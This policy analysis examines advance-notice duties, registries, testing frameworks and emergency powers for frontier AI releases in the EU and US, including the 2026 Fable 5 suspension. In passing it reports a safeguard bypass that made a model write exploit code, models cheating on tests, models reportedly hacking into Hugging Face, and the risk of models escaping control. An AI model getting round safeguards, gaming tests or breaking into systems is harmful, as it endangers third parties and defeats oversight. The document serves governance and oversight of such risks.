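The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires two further documents from developers that sign it. The first is the safety framework, which the developer must confirm within four weeks after the Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The developer then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For a developer's first covered model, the Office might therefore not see the framework until a week before launch.

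The second document is the model report, which covers the particular model and is much more informative. But the developer only has to provide it by the time the model goes on the market, so it doesn't guarantee any advance notice. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days after the launch. For a launch on Monday 1 February, the full report could arrive as late as 22 February.

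The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines since 2 August 2026. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### Registering high-risk systems

The EU's third duty applies to high-risk systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring. The supplier must register itself and the system in an EU database before selling the system or putting it into service. The entry includes the system's purpose, a short description of how it works and the instructions for using it. Most entries will be public, but those for policing and migration go into a restricted section. The Act sets no minimum interval between registering and selling, so a supplier could do both on the same day.

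The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set the requirements for them, but not the section on registration, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. According to a Council of the EU presentation on the draft amendment, no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies. In practice, registration therefore begins on 2 December 2027.

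Many older systems will be exempt. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the requirements apply to systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Under the amending law, one unit already on the market is enough to exempt a whole product line. A supplier could sell its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without registering it. A supplier whose tool is intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

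The register avoids one weakness of New York City's hiring law, which creates no record when an employer decides it is exempt. In the EU, a supplier in a listed field that decides its system poses no significant risk must still register it. But the amending law shortened these entries and removed the summary of the supplier's reasons. A regulator can ask for the full assessment, while a rejected applicant who looks up the tool will see only which exemption the supplier claimed.

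### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It instructed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models before release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives 1 August as the deadline for the framework.

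The order works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

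"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that offers access for two days is still within the order's terms. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public release may come after that. The order rules out using this framework to create any compulsory licensing or "preclearance".

Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not be able to tell on its own whether its model qualifies. The order therefore lets developers ask the government about models still under development. Officials may need to test an unfinished model to answer, so a cautious developer might have to contact them well before the 30 days begin.

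The order covers only hacking ability, so it would not apply to a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at attacking networks. CAISI has separate voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that those agreements also cover biological risks.

The length of the access period was negotiated. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May that allowed up to 90 days, but he rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. BGR says the final text is otherwise substantially the same, and that critics still fear a voluntary system will become compulsory.

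Developers may also feel some pressure to take part already. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

### Proposals for a standards body and a registry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers at first voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. The body would regularly update the benchmarks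 that determine which models qualify, and the scheme could cover open and closed models from any country.

Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. The proposal would then no longer be a notice scheme. It would be pre-market approval, and a developer that had shared its model for 30 days without getting a pass would have to keep waiting. (US drug trials have a 30-day rule of a different kind, which the section on medicines explains.)

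*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes the milder step of having national governments keep a confidential database of frontier models. Developers would have to register a model before public deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year. They wouldn't need a licence or have to meet any safety standard, and for a family of similar models they would only have to keep the entries for the most capable ones up to date.

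McKernon and colleagues would enforce this partly through customers. A developer that failed to register would face a fine based on its turnover, and businesses using a frontier model would have to check that it was on the register. A bank that wanted to build a service on the hacking model would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. This resembles chemical regulation in the EU, where companies must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year.

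### The duties compared

| Duty or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What the notice concerns | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force | A model's existence | Within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will |
| EU Code, safety framework | In use by signatories | The developer's rules | Confirmed at least two weeks before launch; copy to the AI Office within five business days |
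| EU Code, model report | In use by signatories | A release | By launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| EU high-risk registration | In practice from 2 December 2027 | A release | Before sale or first use, with no minimum period |
| California's SB 53, summaries of risk from internal use | In force | Internal use | Normally every three months |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | A release to trusted partners | Access for up to 30 days beforehand |
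| May 2026 draft of that order | Rejected | A release to trusted partners | Access for up to 90 days beforehand |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | A release | Up to 30 days beforehand; later, a compulsory pass |
| McKernon and colleagues' registry | Proposal | A release, then a continuing record | Before public deployment |
| US Commerce Department reporting rule | Proposed in 2024, never in force | Current and planned training | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

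Every duty in the table that is compulsory and in force concerns a model's existence or internal use. No current law in the table guarantees a regulator even one day's notice before a frontier model's public release.

### Hard cases for the trigger

A developer usually deploys a model in stages. If the law requires notice of only one stage, the developer can do a great deal before or after it without giving notice.

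Companies usually deploy a model internally first. The hacking model could be writing code on the company's own servers, with broad permissions, long before anyone outside can buy it. Neither the US order nor the registry proposal requires notice of this. The Article 52 notice should already have revealed that the model exists, but a developer could argue that it didn't owe one, because the definition that Kodama and Chen quote excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. California requires summaries of the developer's risk assessments, but a quarterly summary may arrive nearly three months after staff begin using the model, and the developer can propose a different schedule. A law could close this gap by requiring notice when anyone outside the team that built the model first uses it, or when it first gets access to the company's live systems.

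A developer may next release the model to a few partners. If the law requires notice only of "public release", a developer could supply hundreds of companies without giving notice by calling it a preview. The US order handles this better because its access period ends when the partners get the model. EU law counts supplying a model in the course of business as putting it on the market, even if the customer doesn't pay, so a preview would probably trigger the model report if it included European partners, but probably not if it were only for American ones.

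Advance notice is harder to secure for updates. The Commission's guidelines treat any further training by the developer as part of the same model's life, so an update doesn't normally require a second Article 52 notice. The Code does require an updated report if a change materially undermines the developer's case that the risk is acceptable. For a deliberate change, the developer must finish the updated report before releasing the new version. But it then has five business days to send the report to the AI Office, so it could release the change on Monday and tell the Office the following Monday. The developer is also the first to judge whether a change is material.

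The same rule applies to added tools, which a test based on training compute would miss. The Code lists access to more tools and the use of more computing power while the model is answering as possible reasons for an update.

The notice rule should be strictest for models released with open weights. If a developer runs a model on its own computers and a regulator finds a serious flaw a week after launch, the developer can restrict the model that day. Once the developer has published the weights, anybody can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep running the model. Notice after publication can help defenders prepare, but it comes too late to stop the release. Yet the Code's allowance for submitting a model report 15 business days late also covers open-weight models.

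Other companies can then modify the published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does so normally becomes responsible as the developer of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the hacking model, that threshold is 10^26 operations. A company could remove every safeguard with a tiny fraction of that compute and would not have to give notice under these rules. The original developer's notice should therefore describe how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

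A sensible law would require advance notice of several events: first use outside the development team, first supply to anyone outside the company, a specified increase in the model's abilities or permissions, and publication of its weights. Publishing the weights should require its own notice even if the model has been on sale for months, because the model may be safe enough only with the developer's monitoring.

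### What the notice contains and who reads it

A useful notice identifies the exact version of the system, the planned launch date, the users and countries that will get the system, and a person at the company with authority to delay the launch. Without a named person, officials could spend a week of a two-week notice period finding someone who can answer their questions.

The model report is the most detailed list of contents now in use. The European Commission's Code requires, among other things:

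- the developer's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, its safety margins, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- an account of how it decided to go ahead, and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision
- test results, how testers obtained them, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
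- reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, where confidentiality agreements allow, or an explanation of why there was no outside evaluator
- the developer's general plans for improving the model over the next six months.

The registry entry proposed by McKernon and colleagues would instead mostly describe the model, including its size, training data, hardware and test results. That is enough to keep track of which models exist. The Code's list is better for judging a release, because officials can check the reasoning as well as the facts.

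The random samples help officials check whether a score means what it seems to, but five are not many. If a model cheated in 10% of its test runs, the chance that five random samples would include at least one of those runs is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

With 30 samples, the chance is about 96%. The AI Office can ask for more, and probably should for a model with dangerous abilities.

Documents can't replace access to the model. The US order provides for access but doesn't list any documents, the reverse of the Code. Under the order, officials could find out how well the model hacks and still not know how the developer protects the weights or what its auditor found. A good notice would come with the documents, the latest audit report and working access to the release version, and preferably to a second version with its safeguards off.

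The recipient has to be able to use this information and keep it secret. A file on the hacking model might contain a launch date that competitors would pay for and a list of tricks that defeat the model's safeguards. Developers send their EU documents through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission says protects their confidentiality. The US order requires protection against insiders as well as hackers. The public doesn't need most of the technical detail, so a regulator could publish a short entry at launch with the model's name, the date of the notice and any auditor's name.

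Secrecy may also keep regulators from helping one another. The Code requires an unredacted report unless national security law requires redactions. If the NSA classified its findings about the hacking model, an American developer might be unable to pass them on, and the AI Office could end up judging the same model without the most important test result.

Plans change, so a developer shouldn't face a penalty for an honest forecast that turns out wrong. The Code accepts that information about future business is subject to change. But a developer could abuse this freedom by filing a vague notice for every model it might release, or by replacing the version that officials are testing. A reasonable rule would let a developer postpone a launch with a short message, require a new notice to launch earlier, and restart the notice period if the model, its safeguards or its intended users changed materially.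 A notice could also expire after six months.

### A timeline for the hacking model

The figures of 14, 30 and 90 days all came up in the argument over the US order. To compare them, suppose each were a compulsory minimum before public release and the hacking model had this schedule:

- **6 October 2026:** Training begins. The model passes the EU threshold on 9 October, so the Article 52 notice is due by 23 October at the latest.
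- **4 January 2027:** The main training run ends.
- **18 January:** Engineers start using the model inside the company.
- **1 February:** The developer finishes the safeguards, fixes the release version and files its release notice, with access to the model.

| Notice | Earliest public release | Weekdays available | What there is time for | What there isn't time for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15 February | 10 | Reading the report and running tests that already exist | Repairing a serious flaw and testing again |
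| 30 days | 3 March | 22 | One full round of outside testing, and perhaps a small repair | A second full round |
| 90 days | 2 May | 65 | Two rounds of testing with several weeks for repairs between them, or a short AAL-1 audit | An AAL-2 audit that starts with the notice |

Two weeks is enough for some serious work if the tests are ready. In November, UK AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy 12 times in four days. A set of 300 runs with the same median of 15.4 hours, 20 at a time, would take about ten days. But the scope for the hacking model also requires 500 hours of attacks on its safeguards. Five testers working eight hours a day would need 12.5 working days for that, and two weeks has only ten.

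They could finish within 30 days. That is also just long enough for the 20 business days of pre-release access that the Code recommends for evaluators, according to Kodama and Chen. But if the testers found a serious flaw on day 20, the developer would have ten days to repair it, and the testers would have almost no time to check the repair. Only the 90-day notice leaves enough time for that.

Under the US order's way of counting, the full 30 days would end on 3 March, when trusted partners would get the model. If they had exclusive access for two weeks, the public would get it on 17 March.

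Ninety days is long compared with the time between model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and followed it with GPT-5.2 after 29 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 after 73 days. In the eleven months from GPT-5.2 to November 2026, OpenAI released at least GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, so its releases were less than four months apart on average.

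A long notice period doesn't have to make releases less frequent. A developer that releases a new model every 73 days could file each 90-day notice 17 days before releasing the previous model, and customers would still get new models at the same rate. But each model would be up to 90 days older at release, and a competitor outside the scheme could be more than a full model ahead.

A longer notice period would also leave the regulator with more notices open at once. If six developers each released a model every 73 days, the regulator would receive 30 notices a year. On average, about one would be open at any time under a 14-day rule, two or three under a 30-day rule, and seven or eight under a 90-day rule.

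Splitting the notice in two would recover some of this time. On 4 January, when the main training run ends, the developer could file a preliminary notice stating the model's expected abilities and planned release date, and give testers early access. It would file the full notice on 1 February and, after a 30-day notice period, could still release the model on 3 March. Testers would then have had 58 days to prepare and work, and the regulator would have known about the model two weeks before the engineers began to use it.

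## What a regulator can do with the notice

A regulator that receives the notice on the hacking model can simply file it, or it can question the developer, test the model, help likely victims prepare, or try to stop the launch. The more forceful steps need more legal power, and most need skills and money that regulators are short of.

### Seven uses, from a record to a halt

The table lists the uses from mildest to most forceful. The times and costs are rough estimates.

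| Use | Legal power needed | People and money | Time | What is lost without notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the model | A duty on developers to notify | A few clerks and a secure database | Hours | Officials don't know that the model exists or whom to call about it |
| Ask questions | A power to demand answers, or the developer's goodwill | A few specialists who can recognise a weak answer | Days to two weeks | The answers come after the developer has made its decision |
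| Test it | A right of access, or an agreement | Skilled testers, secure computers and prepared tests; perhaps $500,000 per model | Two to six weeks, plus months to build new tests | The public uses the model before any official has tried it |
| Warn and equip defenders | Permission to share secrets, and the developer's help | Contacts at software makers, hospitals and utilities | Weeks to months | Attackers and defenders start on the same day |
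| Negotiate a staged release | None, though a power held in reserve helps | Senior officials with technical advice | Days to weeks | The developer would have to take the model away from existing customers |
| Object | A statute that lets the regulator delay or forbid a launch | Lawyers, and evidence that would survive an appeal | Weeks | The objection becomes a recall |
| Order a halt | An emergency power over models already in use | All of the above, and staff on call | Hours to issue, weeks to justify | Officials start from nothing, and nobody can recover published weights |

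A register is most useful after something has gone wrong. If an AI agent breaks into a water company's network, a regulator with an up-to-date register can quickly contact every developer whose model might be responsible.

A regulator can ask the developer questions, which takes little effort and can change a launch if done early enough. An official reading the file on the hacking model might ask why the developer tested its safeguards only in English, or which staff can use the version without safeguards. A regulator that employs only lawyers will learn less by asking because it may not notice an evasive answer.

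Early warning helps defenders most when they can fix the weakness a model would exploit. Suppose the hacking model can find a flaw in software used by hospitals. The software's maintainers need 14 days to write a fix, and the hospitals need another 21 to test and install it. If criminals get the model on the same day as the maintainers and find the flaw at once, the hospitals are exposed for 35 days. If the maintainers get the model 30 days before the criminals, the exposure falls to five days. A published fix can also show criminals where the flaw is, so the hospitals need early warning too.

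In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access first and adds others as evidence accumulates. For the hacking model, the first group might be 50 software makers and hospital networks. The developer could agree to widen the release once skilled testers had attacked the safeguards for 500 hours without finding a general way around them. Without an agreed condition, the release may stay limited for as long as officials are worried.

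Halting a model that people already use is much more disruptive for everyone than stopping its launch with an objection. Customers may have built products on the model, and some may be using it to defend their own networks.

### Notice without a power to object

A regulator that can't object to a launch can still record the model, ask questions, help defenders prepare and, if the developer agrees, run tests. It may also find a flaw that the developer would want to fix before customers discover it. Notice also gives officials time to consider using their powers under other laws, such as export controls.

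Advance notice is of little use to a regulator when only a delay would help. Hospitals can install a software update in three weeks, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 30 days. If testers found that a model could help an amateur make a new pathogen, the regulator could do little except try to persuade the developer to wait. It would have the same problem if a developer were about to publish the weights of a dangerous model and refused to reconsider.

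Notice also has little value if the officials who read it don't make the decisions, as appears to have happened in the United States in June 2026.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 episode

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications without human help. It didn't release the model to the public. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the company shared Mythos with 50 organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The White House then opposed a plan to add 70 more. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both these users and the government.

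The government was also arranging to see more models early. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the government had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for voluntary government access to some models before release |
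| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls on both Anthropic models |
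| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 8 July | The government clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, which follows the next day |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5 has fewer.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It directed the company to suspend access to two models for foreign nationals anywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

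The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

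*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that every other model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

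If Anthropic's tests were right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government didn't publish evidence against it.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on export rules that let it send a company a letter imposing an immediate licence requirement, without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Their power depends on what they were controlling:

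- Export law covers the model's weights most clearly. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including people needed to fix the safeguards.
- It may cover some outputs, such as information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block those outputs.
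- It may not cover remote use at all. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law fell short.

No court ruled on these questions, because the department lifted the controls after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

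According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, contribute to standards for later models, and alert officials to malicious use. It separately promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests. The government therefore ended the dispute with fuller advance notice from Anthropic than the executive order had asked for.

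The suspension also hurt defenders. Just Security notes that allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the EU obtained an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days.

The US government had enough notice before Fable 5 launched. Anthropic says that the government and UK AISI had helped to attack the model's safeguards in the preceding weeks. But *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a paper for the think tank Third Way, says that the officials who received the Amazon warning hadn't taken part in the earlier evaluations. It would have been sensible to send the warning straight to the people who had tested the model and ask them how much it changed their assessment.

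They would also have needed a way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such techniques on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first point. A government would want to set its own scale, since a developer shouldn't decide alone when its product is dangerous enough to withdraw.

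### The unpublished testing framework

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme. On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a briefing the next day, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The White House didn't plan to show the framework document to anyone outside the process.

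In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios expected the framework to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property during the government's access of up to 30 days. The scheme reportedly covers only "closed" models, which developers keep under their own control. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, say the exemption applies to cheaper "open" models.

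An exemption for open models is understandable if they are well behind the best closed ones, and the US government couldn't make a Chinese developer take part anyway. But the exemption is a poor permanent rule, because nobody can switch off an open model the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

The government needs to keep its test questions secret, but it could publish its deadlines, the name of the deciding office and the way to challenge a decision without revealing anything useful to a hacker. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

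The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, because these centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. It also recommends public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get models early, since a hospital network that the government leaves out now can't tell why.

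The public may also see less of CAISI's work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order.

### Whether US agencies test before UK AISI

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. UK AISI has usually tested such models before launch. This time, the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold them from the institute until US agencies had finished their own tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the report to Politico, whose sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every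 new frontier model.

The US has some reason to want to test a model first. If the model can find flaws in American military systems, officials may want to fix them before anyone else learns of them. But if US agencies took all of a 30-day notice period, UK AISI wouldn't get the model until launch day. Testing at the same time would give both countries 30 days, and each might find something the other missed.

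UK AISI still had some access after the request, and it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But the request showed that the institute's access depends on another government's policy as well as developers' consent. Britain can't easily fix this by passing a law, because an American company would face conflicting demands if British law required it to share a model and Washington told it not to.

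### The argument that this is licensing without a statute

Congress has not passed a law requiring permission to release an AI model, and Executive Order 14409 says it doesn't authorise a compulsory licensing scheme. The fullest case that one exists anyway is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article also by Conner, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress. It argues that the government now acts as a licensing body would, by setting the standard, influencing who gets a model early, and deciding when the public may have it.

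The release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for this argument. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it began with a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had requested this. He had already told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI launched the model broadly only after the government approved it. The company agreed to this two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

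The government may also be choosing which partners get early access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI must now have their lists of early users approved through a federal programme called Gold Eagle.

An administration official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI did agree to the limits on GPT-5.6, and no published rule required it to. A company may also welcome government tests because they can reassure customers.

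Whether the scheme is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and the Commerce Department then forced it to act. The department's letter probably imposed a literal licence requirement under export law, and the department later said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. One case doesn't prove that officials would do the same to the next company that refused, but a sensible company would allow for the possibility.

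In the American scheme, the government seems to have an informal veto, backed by the threat of export controls. The whole arrangement is still not quite licensing, because nothing in the order stops a developer from launching if it hears nothing, whereas a licensing law would make it wait. For a developer, an informal veto can be worse than a licence, because a licensing law would normally state the criteria, set a deadline and allow an appeal.

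An informal veto is also easier to abuse. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who, before an election, secretly chooses the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened. But when the government suspended Fable 5, it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military's use of the company's models, so many people doubted the government's motives. Even if the decision was sound, officials had no public standard they could use to defend it.

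The objection is mainly to the method. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and Anthropic itself wants officials to have statutory power to block unsafe launches.

### Emergency powers in bills and in EU law

Two American bills would put emergency powers into law, and the EU already has powers that overlap with them.

| | Federal FRONTIER Act | California's AB 1 | EU AI Act |
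|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Bill in the House of Representatives | Bill introduced on 7 December | In force, with fines available since 2 August |
| Who acts | The Secretary of Commerce | The Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission |
| When | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A critical safety incident occurs | A developer breaks its duties, or an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk |
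| What the official can do | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use | Order steps to contain the incident, or the release of information about it | Demand information, evaluate the model, and require safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending.

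According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a licensed auditor, or IVO, that concludes a model presents such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The auditor is asking the Secretary to consider stopping the model, and the referral alone doesn't stop it.

Only developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the past three years would need an IVO. Suppose the developer of the hacking model earned $500 million two years ago, $1 billion last year and $2 billion this year. Its total of $3.5 billion is below the revenue threshold, so no IVO would be watching the model. The Secretary could still issue an order against the developer, but would have to learn of the danger in some other way.

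The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, before completing a technical assessment and, in the most urgent cases, without warning the developer. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. After that, the Secretary could issue a final order lasting 90 days and renew it with fresh findings. A model could therefore be off the market for up to 135 days before the first renewal.

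Courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A suspension as short as Fable 5's could therefore begin and end before any judge looked at the evidence. The developer could ask the Secretary to withdraw the order and would get an answer within 14 days, but the Secretary was also the official who had issued it.

The bill would still have improved on what happened in June. The Secretary would have had to state the reasons, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and to inform Congress within three days. The Amazon technique plainly wouldn't have met the test on Anthropic's account, though it might have on Sacks's.

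The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still use export controls as before by saying that the concern was spying or a lesser danger. Congress could close this gap by applying the same safeguards to any federal order that takes a frontier model off the market.

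Sexton points out that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the earlier Great American AI Act draft requires anyone to decide whether a model should be blocked before it reaches the public. An emergency order can prevent a launch, but only if somebody has already noticed the danger.

California's bill AB 1 responds partly to uncertainty about which incidents developers must report. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether that or any other incident in the past year met the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's existing law.

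AB 1 would cover such incidents and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state's Office of Emergency Services could then issue an emergency order. For example, if the hacking model had escaped its developer's test network, the office might order the developer to shut the model down and tell affected companies what the model had done.

The FRONTIER Act would partly conflict with AB 1. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. That would probably block AB 1's requirements for faster reports and for evaluators inside companies. AB 1's power to contain an incident might survive, but California would be less likely to hear about the incident in time.

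Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can first demand documents and other information from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

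The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $2 billion in revenue, 3% is $60 million. Breaking a FRONTIER Act order could cost $10 million a day for each violation, so a single violation would reach $60 million in six days.

The Commission's powers are broader than the Secretary's would be, because it doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent. But the Commission would probably act more slowly, since officials may need to request information, evaluate the model and hear the developer before they can require a recall. Officials may also receive the model report only on launch day, so they will often begin this work when Europeans are already using the product. A recall would apply only to the EU market.

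### Budgets and staff

In the previous section's example, six developers each release a model every 73 days, which produces 30 notices a year. CAISI's annual budget is $15 million, according to Sexton. If CAISI spent its whole budget on those notices, it would have $500,000 for each, about the price of one AAL-1 audit, the most limited kind. It would have nothing left for building new tests or studying models already in use.

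UK AISI is much better funded. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year (nearly $90 million) and more than 100 technical staff. The budget comes to about $3 million for each of 30 notices, although the institute also has to pay for its own research.

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they include lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI. The Commission set aside about €9 million for outside contractors to help with testing. If it spent all of that on 30 models, it would have €300,000 for each. The office may also face more models than US regulators, because the EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act.

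The number of staff may matter more than the money. If each notice needs ten specialists for 30 days, 30 notices take about 25 specialist-years. UK AISI could manage that with a quarter of its technical staff. At $250,000 a person, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 60 people, with nothing left for computing. A one-hour reporting rule adds to the load, because keeping one qualified person on duty day and night takes at least five employees.

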